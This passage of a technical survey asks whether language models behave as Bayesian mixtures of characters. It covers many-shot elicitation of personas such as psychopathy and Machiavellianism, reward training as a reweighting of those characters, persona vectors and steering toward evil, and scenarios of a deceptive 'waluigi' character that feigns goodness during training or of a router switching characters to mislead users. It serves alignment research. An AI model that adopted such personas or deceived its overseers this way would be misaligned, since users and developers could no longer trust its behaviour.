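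Suppose a model of the two writers predicts perfectly from the last ten sentences and ignores everything earlier. While it writes as the rude writer, the evidence in the window favors the polite writer only if at least seven of the ten sentences are polite, which happens in about one in 1,160 windows. The model would therefore stay in one character for a very long time and then occasionally switch. An exact mixture never switches characters, so this model's characters would be long phases within one component.

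The sampling method can also change the number of components. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the standard conditions for a fixed-window text model to have one long-run distribution. One condition is that every context can eventually lead to every other. Many programs never choose very unlikely tokens, which can make some contexts unreachable from others. Repeating one phrase forever would then count as a component, even though it is hardly a character.

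### What would make the phrase well defined

A distribution does determine which openings are equivalent, without extra assumptions. Riechers and colleagues put two openings in the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities to every possible continuation. These states don't depend on how one splits the model. But they are not components, because the memoryless writer has one predictive state and the two-writer mixture has a different one for nearly every combination of rude and polite sentences.

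We can speak of "the components of this model" only after we fix the distribution, including the sampling settings, any standing instructions and the length of the texts, and then restrict the permitted components until only one split remains. For endless stationary text, long-run frequencies determine a unique split. For text of ordinary length, requiring conditional independence between distant passages looks more practical.

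A tester could have a base model write many long texts, take three widely separated passages from each, and sort every passage into one of ten categories of tone. If the passages were independent once the character was known, the result of Allman and colleagues implies that these data would almost always determine up to 14 characters and their weights, provided the tester knew how many characters there were. But passages from one text usually also share a topic, so the recovered classes might be combinations such as "angry about politics" and "angry about football". The tester would have to control for topic or accept components finer than characters.

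Such a test would also recover only how often each character uses each tone, not the probability of each sentence under each character, which is needed to calculate the distance β in the elicitation bound. And the tester would have to decide which of the recovered classes to count as ill-behaved before α could be calculated.

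## Do models shift between characters as a mixture would?

If a model is a mixture of two fixed characters, its behavior should change in a predictable way as evidence for one of them builds up. Researchers can test this even if the components are hard to identify, by putting more and more examples of one character's behavior in a prompt and comparing the model's replies with the prediction.

### The predicted curve

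Suppose a prompt contains N examples x₁…x_N, and that the examples are independent within each component. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds on component P₋, meaning the logarithm of its weight divided by the weight of P₊, are

log(α/(1 − α)) + Σ log(P₋(xᵢ)/P₊(xᵢ)).

Each example adds one term to the sum, so on average the log-odds rise linearly with N. If the examples are typical of P₋, the slope is the KL divergence between the components. The slope is steeper if someone picks only the examples that most favor P₋. A sentence from the rude writer adds 2.63 nats on average, but a rude sentence adds ln 40, or 3.69 nats.

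When a component's log-odds rise in a straight line, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a component starts with a weight of one in a thousand and each example adds half a nat to its log-odds. Its weight is 1.2% after five examples, 13% after ten, 64% after 15 and 96% after 20. The model's behavior shifts from that of one component to that of the other along the same curve. A user would see almost no change at first and then an abrupt one, although every example carried the same amount of evidence.

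### Five personas and up to 128 examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, looked for this curve in real models. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a general tendency to agree would not look like a persona.

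The researchers gave the model between 0 and 128 questions already answered as the persona would answer them, and recorded the probability it assigned to the persona's answer to a new question. They averaged this over 100 random sequences for each number of examples. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. They also steered the model toward or away from each persona, which their formula treats as adding a constant to the log-odds:

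log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−η).

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a and γ set how much the steering and the examples count, respectively. Bigelow and colleagues call the exponent α, but this report uses η because α is already the weight of the ill-behaved component.

They fitted the four constants separately to each question set, using 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. For two other post-trained models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.98 and 0.97. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely option, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed the same kind of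 curve but needed only a few examples.

This is good accuracy for a formula with four constants, but the held-out data were blocks of neighboring steering strengths. The fit had already used every number of examples up to 128, so the correlation of 0.98 does not show that the formula holds beyond that. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the formula fits averages better than individual prompts. If the model switched suddenly in each of the 100 sequences, but at different points, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

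The curve also appears in an experiment with no persona, in which the model had to label the sentiment of financial sentences after the researchers had swapped the meanings of the labels. The correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show. The S-shape is therefore evidence about how models learn from examples in general.

The formula also treats the persona's weight as equal to the probability of the persona's answer, which assumes that the persona always gives its characteristic answer and the alternative never does. The rude writer, who is polite in a fifth of sentences, would violate this assumption. A persona that is certain to be present but answers inconsistently could look the same as a consistent one that is only probably present.

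### Later examples count for less

With two components and independent examples, η would be zero and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues instead use a power of N below 1, because earlier research found that predictions improve with prompt length according to a power law. The table shows the effect on a component that starts at one in a thousand, using a power of ½ chosen only for illustration.

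| Examples in the prompt | Weight if each example adds 0.5 nats | Weight if N examples add √N nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 75% | 5.2% |
| 32 | 99.99% | 22% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 128 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The right-hand column is compatible with the relaxed elicitation bound, under which the total evidence may also grow as the prompt's length raised to a power below 1. Elicitation still works under this slower growth, but making the component rarer becomes a better defense. If training cut the initial weight from one in a thousand to one in a million, the number of examples needed for even odds would double from 14 to 28 with linear growth, but quadruple from 48 to 191 with the slower growth. However, the fit covers only 128 examples, and over that range it is hard to distinguish evidence that keeps growing slowly from evidence that eventually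 stops growing.

Diminishing evidence rules out a mixture of two fixed characters whose answers are independent, but a richer mixture can produce it. One example is the earlier pool of writers whose rates of rudeness are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After n rude sentences, the evidence for an always-rude writer over this pool is log(n + 1), which is 2.4 nats after ten sentences and 4.6 after a hundred. It grows slowly because each rude sentence shifts the pool toward its ruder members, who are harder to tell from the always-rude writer. Real alternatives to a persona probably form a pool of this kind, since "not a psychopath" covers many characters. Averaging across sequences could also contribute, because sequences with uninformative examples cross over later and stretch out the average curve.

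### Fitted priors

In 2024, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), had derived a curve that keeps a component's weight separate from its behavior. With two components, the probability of the next example after n similar ones is

(ρ₁p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn)),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the initial weights, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the components give to each example, and K sets how much one example counts. With K = 1, this is the same calculation as in the two-writer example.

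Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on small networks they had trained on equal shares of text from five artificial sources. The fitted weights were noisy but roughly equal, so the method approximately recovered a known mixture. But curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data just as well. The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 2.8% for the Bayesian curve and 2.7% for a simple power law. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve's error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the other curves.

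They then trained the networks further on text from one source. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted mixture weights moved abruptly toward that source. With enough training, the networks also became worse at predicting text from the other sources, so the components themselves had changed. Light post-training may therefore act mainly on the mixture weights, while heavier training also changes the characters.

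Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that post-training lowers the initial weight of harmful behavior but doesn't make that behavior harder to bring back with examples. In the terms of the elicitation theorem, α falls but β does not, so a longer prompt can undo the training. This conclusion depends on their formula, which uses the same K for every example. Unlike the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, it cannot represent each additional example adding less evidence, so the fitted weights may be inaccurate.

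### Feeding a model its own samples

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Suppose a predictor sees 50 flips of a coin of unknown bias, generates a 51st flip, adds it to the list and repeats the process. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the predictor's forecast for flip 100, averaged over many such continuations, should equal its forecast for flip 51. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale, and any Bayesian predictor's forecasts for exchangeable data must form one.

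The test can detect faulty updating. Suppose the earlier network, which raises the rude writer's weight to only 0.3 after a rude sentence, updates correctly after polite ones. It gives a rude first sentence a probability of 9.8%, but its forecast for a rude second sentence, averaged over the first sentences it generates, is only 5.9%. A tester could detect this drop without knowing anything about the two writers. Passing shows much less, because the memoryless writer, whose forecast never changes, also passes.

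Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. The models continued lists of coin flips, lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The prompts stated that the observations were independent. For coin flips and bell-curve numbers, the researchers generated 200 continuations per setting and checked whether the drift was within the range that a true Bayesian predictor would show by chance 95% of the time.

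On coin flips, most models stayed within this range when the continuation was half as long as the original data, with GPT-4 as the main exception. They left it more often when the continuation was twice as long. Given 100 flips and asked for a thousand more, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B drifted steadily toward 1, one of the two outcomes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the diagnosis task.

When the numbers came from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the drift test, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's samples varied too little, with a variance of 0.711. A Bayesian predictor's samples must have a variance slightly above 1, because the predictor is also uncertain about the mean.

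Some failure over long continuations is unsurprising because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model with a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably go wrong somewhere in a long text. With a 1% chance per step, it does so in 63% of 100-step continuations. This is a reason to give more weight to the short continuations, where the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only post-trained models in the comparison, generally did worst. That fits Kang and colleagues' view that post-training takes a model further from a mixture, although two models are not much evidence.

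The test depends on the data being exchangeable, which ordinary text is not. The moody writer fails it because, after a rude sentence, the chance of rudeness is 66% for the next sentence but 45% for the one after. A failure therefore rules out a mixture of sources that each produce independent observations, but not a mixture in the weak sense, because every distribution can be written as one. A model of internet text might give some weight to people who make up coin flips and avoid long runs, and an exact mixture that included them would also fail.

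### How much do the violations matter?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that exact Bayesian prediction fails, and measure how much worse the models' predictions are as a result. After 256 examples, predictions by Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than the Bayesian ones for two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits worse for four (a bit is 0.69 nats). These errors are small, but errors are easiest to keep small with this much data, because a predictor that simply copied the observed frequencies would do about as well.

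The results with few examples are more informative, because that is where a Bayesian account differs from simple counting. Chlon and colleagues averaged the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions over different orderings of the same examples. With four possible outcomes, the model's excess loss was then 0.116 bits after four examples and 0.005 after 256. Even after four examples, though, its predictions were much closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies, which give zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. This supports a roughly Bayesian account when there are few examples.

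They also traced some of the failure to how transformers represent word order. Small transformers they trained on coin flips without position information gave the same prediction for every ordering of the flips. With any of four standard position encodings, the order affected the predictions slightly. Ordinary language models are therefore not built to be exactly exchangeable, and they could hardly handle normal text without position information.

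Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier answers kept in context. The average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) describes a similar pattern in prior-data fitted networks, which are trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. The spread of their forecasts shrinks slightly over the first few steps and then stays constant.

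A forecast can settle at a different level from where it began. On a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered each question once but 50% when the researchers used its long run of repeated answers. Some of this drop may come from the different instructions. Accuracy returned to 78% when five of the model's ordinary answers came first. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The average can stay still while individual runs overreact in opposite directions.

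Nardo conjectures that long conversations end with the bad character in control. An exact mixture gives no reason to expect this, but the coin-flip results show that real models can drift in one direction as they generate text, so the conjecture might still be true of them. Researchers could test it by letting a model answer persona questions and feeding back its own answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a suitable statistic, the slope of a regression of the change in a belief on the initial belief, which is zero if the martingale property holds.

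The experiments support the mixture as an approximate model of behavior. A fitted curve will probably give a useful estimate of whether ten or a hundred examples will bring out a persona in a particular model. But the elicitation theorem needs more than an approximate fit. Its prompts may be rare texts on which the evidence is unusually strong, and the mixture could be far off on those even if its average error on typical coin flips is small. The theorem also needs the evidence to keep accumulating at every length, but the clearest departures from Bayesian prediction appear in long continuations.

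### What a good fit leaves open

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on a known mixture, as Riechers and colleagues did. Their training data were flips of coins with biases drawn evenly from 0 to 1. To find out what the model had learned, they had it generate many long sequences and recorded the share of ones in each. With no prompt, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the true biases. After a prompt with five ones in 32 flips, the shares closely followed the distribution that Bayes' rule gives.

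They used whole sequences because different beliefs can produce the same forecast for a single observation, as with the memoryless writer and the two-writer mixture. Bigelow and colleagues measured only one answer per prompt, so such cases can't be distinguished from their data. If a persona's answer has a probability of 50%, the model could be divided between two consistent characters, or it could have one character that is undecided on every question.

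A network trained on a mixture doesn't necessarily keep the mixture's components. Aswadi and colleagues confirm an earlier finding about networks trained on a finite list of tasks, such as a fixed set of coins. If the set is small, the network behaves as if only those coins exist, but if the set is large, it behaves as if any bias were possible, even though considering only the coins in the set would predict the training data better. If the same happens with the vast number of authors in a real corpus, a language model may treat character as varying continuously, with no separate component for each author.

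## Do samples show distinct characters before and after post-training?

One way to sample from a mixture over whole texts is to draw one component at random, according to the weights, and generate the whole text from it. If a trained model is a mixture of characters in the same sense, each of its samples should keep one character to the end, even when the sample is long.

### Drawing a character and keeping it

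The twenty-questions game of Shanahan and colleagues, in which a regenerated answer can name a different object, seems to contradict this. An exact mixture behaves the same way, because

Σₖ αₖPₖ(s₁…sₙ) = Πₜ Σₖ wₖ(s₁…sₜ₋₁) Pₖ(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁),

where wₖ is the weight of component k after the text so far. On the left, a program draws one component and keeps it. On the right, it draws a new component before every sentence, using the updated weights. Both procedures give every text the same probability. For two rude sentences from the two writers, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² and the right side is 9.8% × 65.7%, and both come to 6.4%.

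A network computes its activations from the text so far, so it has nowhere to store a choice that the text leaves open. A model that writes private reasoning before it replies can store its choice of object by naming it there. Regenerating the answer shows which objects are still possible and how likely each is, but not whether the model is a mixture.

A better test is to compare many continuations of the same text. Suppose a tester generates 100 long continuations of a text that opens with one rude sentence. With the two-writer mixture, about 82 should be mostly rude and about 18 almost entirely polite. With the moody writer, all 100 would contain about the same share of rude sentences. A similar check works for the game. If 30 of 100 regenerated answers name an animal, a chatbot asked at that same point whether the object is an animal should say yes about 30% of the time. Whenever it says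 yes, the object it later reveals should be an animal.

Kang and colleagues describe the same forking with personas. If a model is given a few demographic traits and run twice, the further traits that emerge in one run may contradict those in the other. They don't count this as an error, since many different people fit a short description and each run is consistent with only some of them. Their remedy is to add every new trait to the prompt before the next question, or to begin with a life story so detailed that few people fit it.

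*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes close to testing commitment directly. G. prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then measured the surprisal of each token in the replies (higher when the model gives the token a lower probability) with the same model prompted as a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original role. The gap had narrowed by token 80, as one would expect if the model was inferring the character from the earlier tokens.

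If the model is a mixture in which the pirate has weight w under the assistant prompt, it gives every text at least w times the probability that the pirate gives it. The model's total extra surprise, compared with the pirate's, can then never exceed log(1/w), which is 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million. If all of the extra surprise came in the first 20 tokens, the average gap over the first 80 tokens would be a quarter of the average over the first 20. But the gap between the running averages that G. plots can also narrow while the total keeps growing without limit, in which case no fixed weight would fit.

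Samples sometimes lose their character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its reply by denying it, and retracted the denial in the next lines. They attribute this reversal to the network portraying the Assistant badly. They also cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which a chatbot asked to repeat one word many times eventually drifted into text resembling its pre-training data. A mixture could give some weight to texts with such breaks in character, but its components would then be kinds of text rather than characters.

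### Base models and human variety

The best evidence that models have many characters before post-training is how varied their samples are. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. They took conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI models, and two sets of task-oriented dialogues about travel and bookings. Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next turn, which the researchers compared with what the person actually wrote.

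Their first measure compares a model's average surprise at its own samples (its self-entropy) with its average surprise at the human's words. The two should be about equal if the model's distribution matches the human one, and they were nearly equal for base models. For post-trained models, average surprise was very low on their own text and much higher on the human text.

The second measure, MAUVE, converts utterances into numerical vectors, groups them into clusters and compares how often human and generated utterances fall into each cluster. A score of 1 means the human and generated utterances are indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, and the post-trained models scored well below that. In every pair, the base model also produced more varied replies to the same Reddit conversation than its post-trained version did.

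In one travel dialogue, a speaker had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both said only that they were fine, while the post-trained model replied with its travel plans and seating requirements. On average, post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 listed preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

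The base models continued a transcript, while the post-trained models were told to imitate the user, so some of the difference may come from the instruction. But the results fit the idea that a base model covers a wide range of speakers and that post-training narrows that range.

They don't show that the range consists of separate components. When the memoryless writer who is rude in 9.8% of sentences is scored as a model of the two-writer corpus, its surprise averages exactly the same on its own sentences as on the corpus, 0.32 nats, although this model contains neither writer. On long texts, the true mixture averages only 0.14 nats on both, because the earlier sentences soon show who is writing. Equal surprise therefore can't distinguish the two models, and neither can MAUVE applied to one utterance at a time.

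The task also never required a model to keep up a character of its own, because each turn it generated followed a real conversation whose earlier turns came from the human. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models may lose track of a person's inner state over long contexts, which is where a mixture of characters and an imitation of one would behave differently.

The measure closest to persistence compares sequences of up to three turns in the booking dialogues, with each turn labeled by what it does, such as requesting or informing. On this measure, the advantage of base models almost disappears. On a scale where 0 means identical, the larger Mistral model's distance from human sequences was 0.330 before post-training and 0.346 after. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, it was 0.325 before and 0.321 after. Part of these distances may come from the labels, because the human turns had existing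 annotations while a classifier labeled the generated ones.

Even perfect agreement with humans would not show how many components there are, because the speaker's state z in Kang and colleagues' formula varies continuously, with no natural boundaries between speakers.

### What reward training would do to a mixture

During post-training, developers often score a model's outputs and train it to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If this training reached its optimum, we could calculate its effect on a mixture.

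Let P be the original distribution over texts, r(x) the reward for a text x, and τ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from π to P. This quantity equals

τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(x) = P(x)e^(r(x)/τ)/Z

and Z is the average of e^(r/τ) over P. Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, the optimum is π\*. It multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales. If P is a mixture, then so is π\*, with components and weights

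Pₖ′(x) = Pₖ(x)e^(r(x)/τ)/Zₖ and αₖ′ = αₖZₖ/Σⱼ αⱼZⱼ,

where Zₖ is the average of e^(r/τ) over component k. Training tilts every component toward its own better-scoring texts and multiplies its weight by its average tilt.

Suppose everything the rude writer produces scores 10 units of r/τ lower than everything the polite writer produces. The tilt is constant within each writer, so neither writer changes, but the rude writer's odds fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. This reduces the rude writer's weight from 0.1 to about 5 in a million. A rude sentence in the prompt still multiplies those odds by 40, so four of them raise the weight to 93%, whereas before post-training one raised it to 82%.

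Usually the reward also varies within a component. Suppose each rude sentence lowers the reward by one unit and every text has ten sentences. The rude writer's weight drops to about 0.01%, and the share of the writer's sentences that are rude falls from 80% to 60%. Training has then changed the character as well as its weight, and it has also changed the distance between the components.

In *R2A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) base a training method on a similar split. They write a model's behavior as an integral over hidden persona states, with one factor for selecting a state and another for how that state shapes the reply. The first corresponds to the weights and the second to the components. Because the selection can't be observed, they reward a proxy, which is whether the reply takes the right one of eight courses of action, such as asking for missing information or declining. They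 assume the integral without testing it, and the method could work well even if no such states existed.

Real training departs from the formula. Developers usually reward replies to prompts, so each prompt has its own optimum and the average tilt Zₖ depends on the prompt. The new weights need not result from updating any single prior by Bayes' rule. The formula also makes no predictions about text unlike the training prompts. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model would.

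The prompts also limit which characters training can remove. Nardo's "waluigi" gets the same reward as the good character while it pretends to be good. If it pretends on every training prompt, the two characters have the same average tilt, and training does not change the ratio of their weights.

The formula adjusts each text separately, but a network has to store all the adjustments in shared parameters, so an adjustment for one text also affects others. In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide its task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the model favored the outcome the Assistant would like, while the base model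 typically gave each outcome about 50%. The effect appeared in the user's message, although developers train the Assistant's replies.

Post-training also uses new dialogues, not just rewards. These dialogues can teach the model to write text that the base model would almost never produce, whereas the formula can only rescale existing probabilities. The reward and the starting point can change too. Zhang and colleagues score each reply relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and they measure the penalty from a model already trained on examples of the persona. With a small τ, the optimum concentrates on the few best-scoring texts, which would reduce variety within every character. Kang and colleagues found a narrow range of replies after post-training, which is consistent with this effect but also with a fall in the weights of all characters except one.

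### The persona selection model and its rivals

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines characters learned in pre-training into the Assistant, a view they call the persona selection model. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a reply that a sarcastic person would give makes a sarcastic Assistant more likely.

In the strictest version of this view, training only updates a distribution over hypotheses about who is writing. The reward formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(r/τ) in place of the likelihood. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong. Besides the coin toss, they point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when asked to continue a document that begins as instructions for making anthrax, even though no Assistant is speaking. They also cite research that found that a small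 share of internal features appear only in post-trained models.

They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and say they are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. Their post describes several alternatives, each with different consequences for the mixture. One is the "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask.

| View | Where behavior comes from | Consequence for a mixture |
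|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Simulated characters only, with the network merely running them | Training reweights and refines the components |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that picks the character | The weights follow the prompt in ways that Bayes' rule would not predict |
| Actor | Another character, who is playing the Assistant | Two components may write the same text until the actor steps out of the role |
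| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant is one figure | A component is a whole plot, and the Assistant may change halfway through |
| Shoggoth | Goals of the network itself, unlike any character's | Some of the distribution belongs to no character |

Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice lying, or it could learn to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled even though neither character lies.

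The reward formula produces this switch. If Bob has a weight of 1% after a question about the Olympics, and Alice's answers to it score 10 units lower than his, training raises his weight to 99.6%. On every other topic, Alice's answers score higher, so Bob stays rare. The result is still a weighted sum for each prompt, but an estimate of Bob's weight from questions about cooking would be badly wrong for questions about sport.

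A reader replying to Marks and colleagues' post objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. Much of the theory's support comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, goes on to behave badly in general. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would have explained the opposite result just as easily. A co-author answered that the code in those experiments looks far worse than ordinary carelessness and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training.

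Under Bayes' rule, both are partly right. If malicious people write such code more often than others do, the weight on malice should rise, however rare malice was to begin with. The size of the effect depends on the initial weight and on how much more often malicious people write such code. Without those numbers, the theory predicts only the direction of the effect and is consistent with anything from a trace of bad behavior to a great deal.

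Another reader expected heavy reinforcement learning to distort the existing persona rather than switch the model to a new one. In the formula, that would be a tilt within one component, and an elicitation bound calculated for the old component would not apply to the distorted one. A third reader asked why nothing should exist between a crude router and a sophisticated shoggoth. The authors agreed that they had named only a few points on a spectrum.

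Minder and colleagues come closer to the forward prediction that the first reader wanted. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, to about a tenth of the documents in a pre-training set, each after a special marker for the assistant. They then compared models that saw the reflections throughout pre-training with models that saw them only near the end, and gave both the same post-training. The models that saw them throughout made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas they had not trained on. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one with 3 billion, which also had five times as much training text.

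The benefit shrank when the post-training dialogues didn't match the persona in the reflections. This supports the claim that the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training, and shows that post-training doesn't automatically select the intended one. Minder and colleagues suppose that an ordinary Assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers, which makes it a blend rather than a mixture. A blend of the rude and polite writers might be slightly rude in every text, whereas a mixture of them would be very rude in a few.

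### Equal characters or one default?

After post-training, a model may favor some characters over others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that post-training moves models toward one region of persona space but ties them to it only loosely. G. studied the same question by testing which texts a model identifies as its own while playing different characters.

G. told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and to summarize 30 news articles in one sentence each as every character. The model then read the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as the plain Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. For every character's summaries, the model most often said it had written them when it was playing that character, on average 78% of the time.

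The other answers fell into two clusters. The plain Assistant, librarian, professor, robot and a few others often claimed one another's summaries. The poet, pirate, dragon, wizard and Shakespeare did the same among themselves. Claims between clusters were close to zero. Within the second cluster, the claims were lopsided. As the pirate, the model claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it claimed 30% of the pirate's.

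When the model read a character's summary as the plain Assistant, it claimed the summary as its own less often the more uncertain it was of the next word, on average, compared with reading the summary as the character who wrote it (a correlation of −0.81). The same comparison with the real author did not predict the answers of more colorful characters, such as the pirate. Comparing their uncertainty with the Assistant's on the same text did.

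G. used each of the 22 other characters as the reference in place of the Assistant, to check whether any would work as well. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant ranked among the best three of the 23 references. For readers that resembled the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. The base model was not a good reference for them either, ranking between 11th and 19th.

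G. suggests that the model performs an implicit Bayesian test with the Assistant as the standard alternative, but does not test this mechanism. The explanation is geometric: a prompt such as "You are a pirate" shifts the activations away from the Assistant's, so the Assistant stays nearby while the dragon does not. Describing characters' activations as offsets from the Assistant is no evidence that it is the standard alternative, because they can be measured from any starting point. The ranking of the 23 references is better evidence.

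A very unequal mixture would produce part of the same result. If the Assistant holds nearly all the weight that the pirate does not, then "someone else wrote this" in effect means "the Assistant wrote this". The pirate's claim to the dragon's summaries is harder to explain this way. Suppose the pirate has a weight of 0.5, the Assistant 0.49 and the dragon 0.01, and a summary is 10 nats more probable under the dragon than under the pirate. Bayes' rule then favors the dragon over the pirate by about 440 to 1, so the model should disown the summary. Instead, it claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, which suggests that the dragon was hardly among the alternatives, even though the same network writes as a dragon whenever it is prompted to.

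One default character with variations fits these results better than a set of equal components. But the evidence covers only one model and single sentences, and the claims are answers to a question about authorship, which may not reflect how the model generates text. G. also created every character by giving a post-trained model a short instruction, which would tend to produce variations on the Assistant whatever else the network contained. A fairer test for separate characters would start with the base model and establish each character through several pages of that character's own writing, without any instruction to play a part.

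## Are characters separate directions inside the model?

Samples and authorship questions test a model through its outputs, but researchers have also looked for characters in its activations. They usually find a direction for each trait or role and measure how the directions relate to one another. If every character had an independent direction, the network would at least contain the kind of separate parts that a mixture of characters suggests.

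### How to make a persona vector

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model takes the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes pairs of standing instructions, one calling for the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses five pairs of instructions and forty questions, and holds back half of the questions for testing. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only the pairs in which the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

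The researchers then record the activations for each answer at one layer, which is one of the network's successive stages of computation, and average them over the answer's tokens. The persona vector is

v = (mean activation of answers with the trait) − (mean activation of answers without it).

Steering with this vector adds c·v at every token, where a positive c strengthens the trait and a negative c weakens it.

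Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). As Lambert describes the results, a model steered toward evil gives slightly less ethical advice at c = 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. The position of the activations along a vector at the end of a prompt also predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. To help find training examples likely to change the trait, developers can measure how much each example's activations differ from the original model's along the vector.

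These directions appear early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout pre-training. Base models don't follow standing instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, although the vector for humor had barely any effect even at the end. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished assistant. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training builds the Assistant from material the base model already has.

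Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers traits, not whole characters. A villain and a strict judge may both be harsh, so a vector for harshness doesn't separate them.

### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* applies a similar method to whole roles in three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, the researchers computed a separate vector for each of the first two groups that had at least ten answers, which produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

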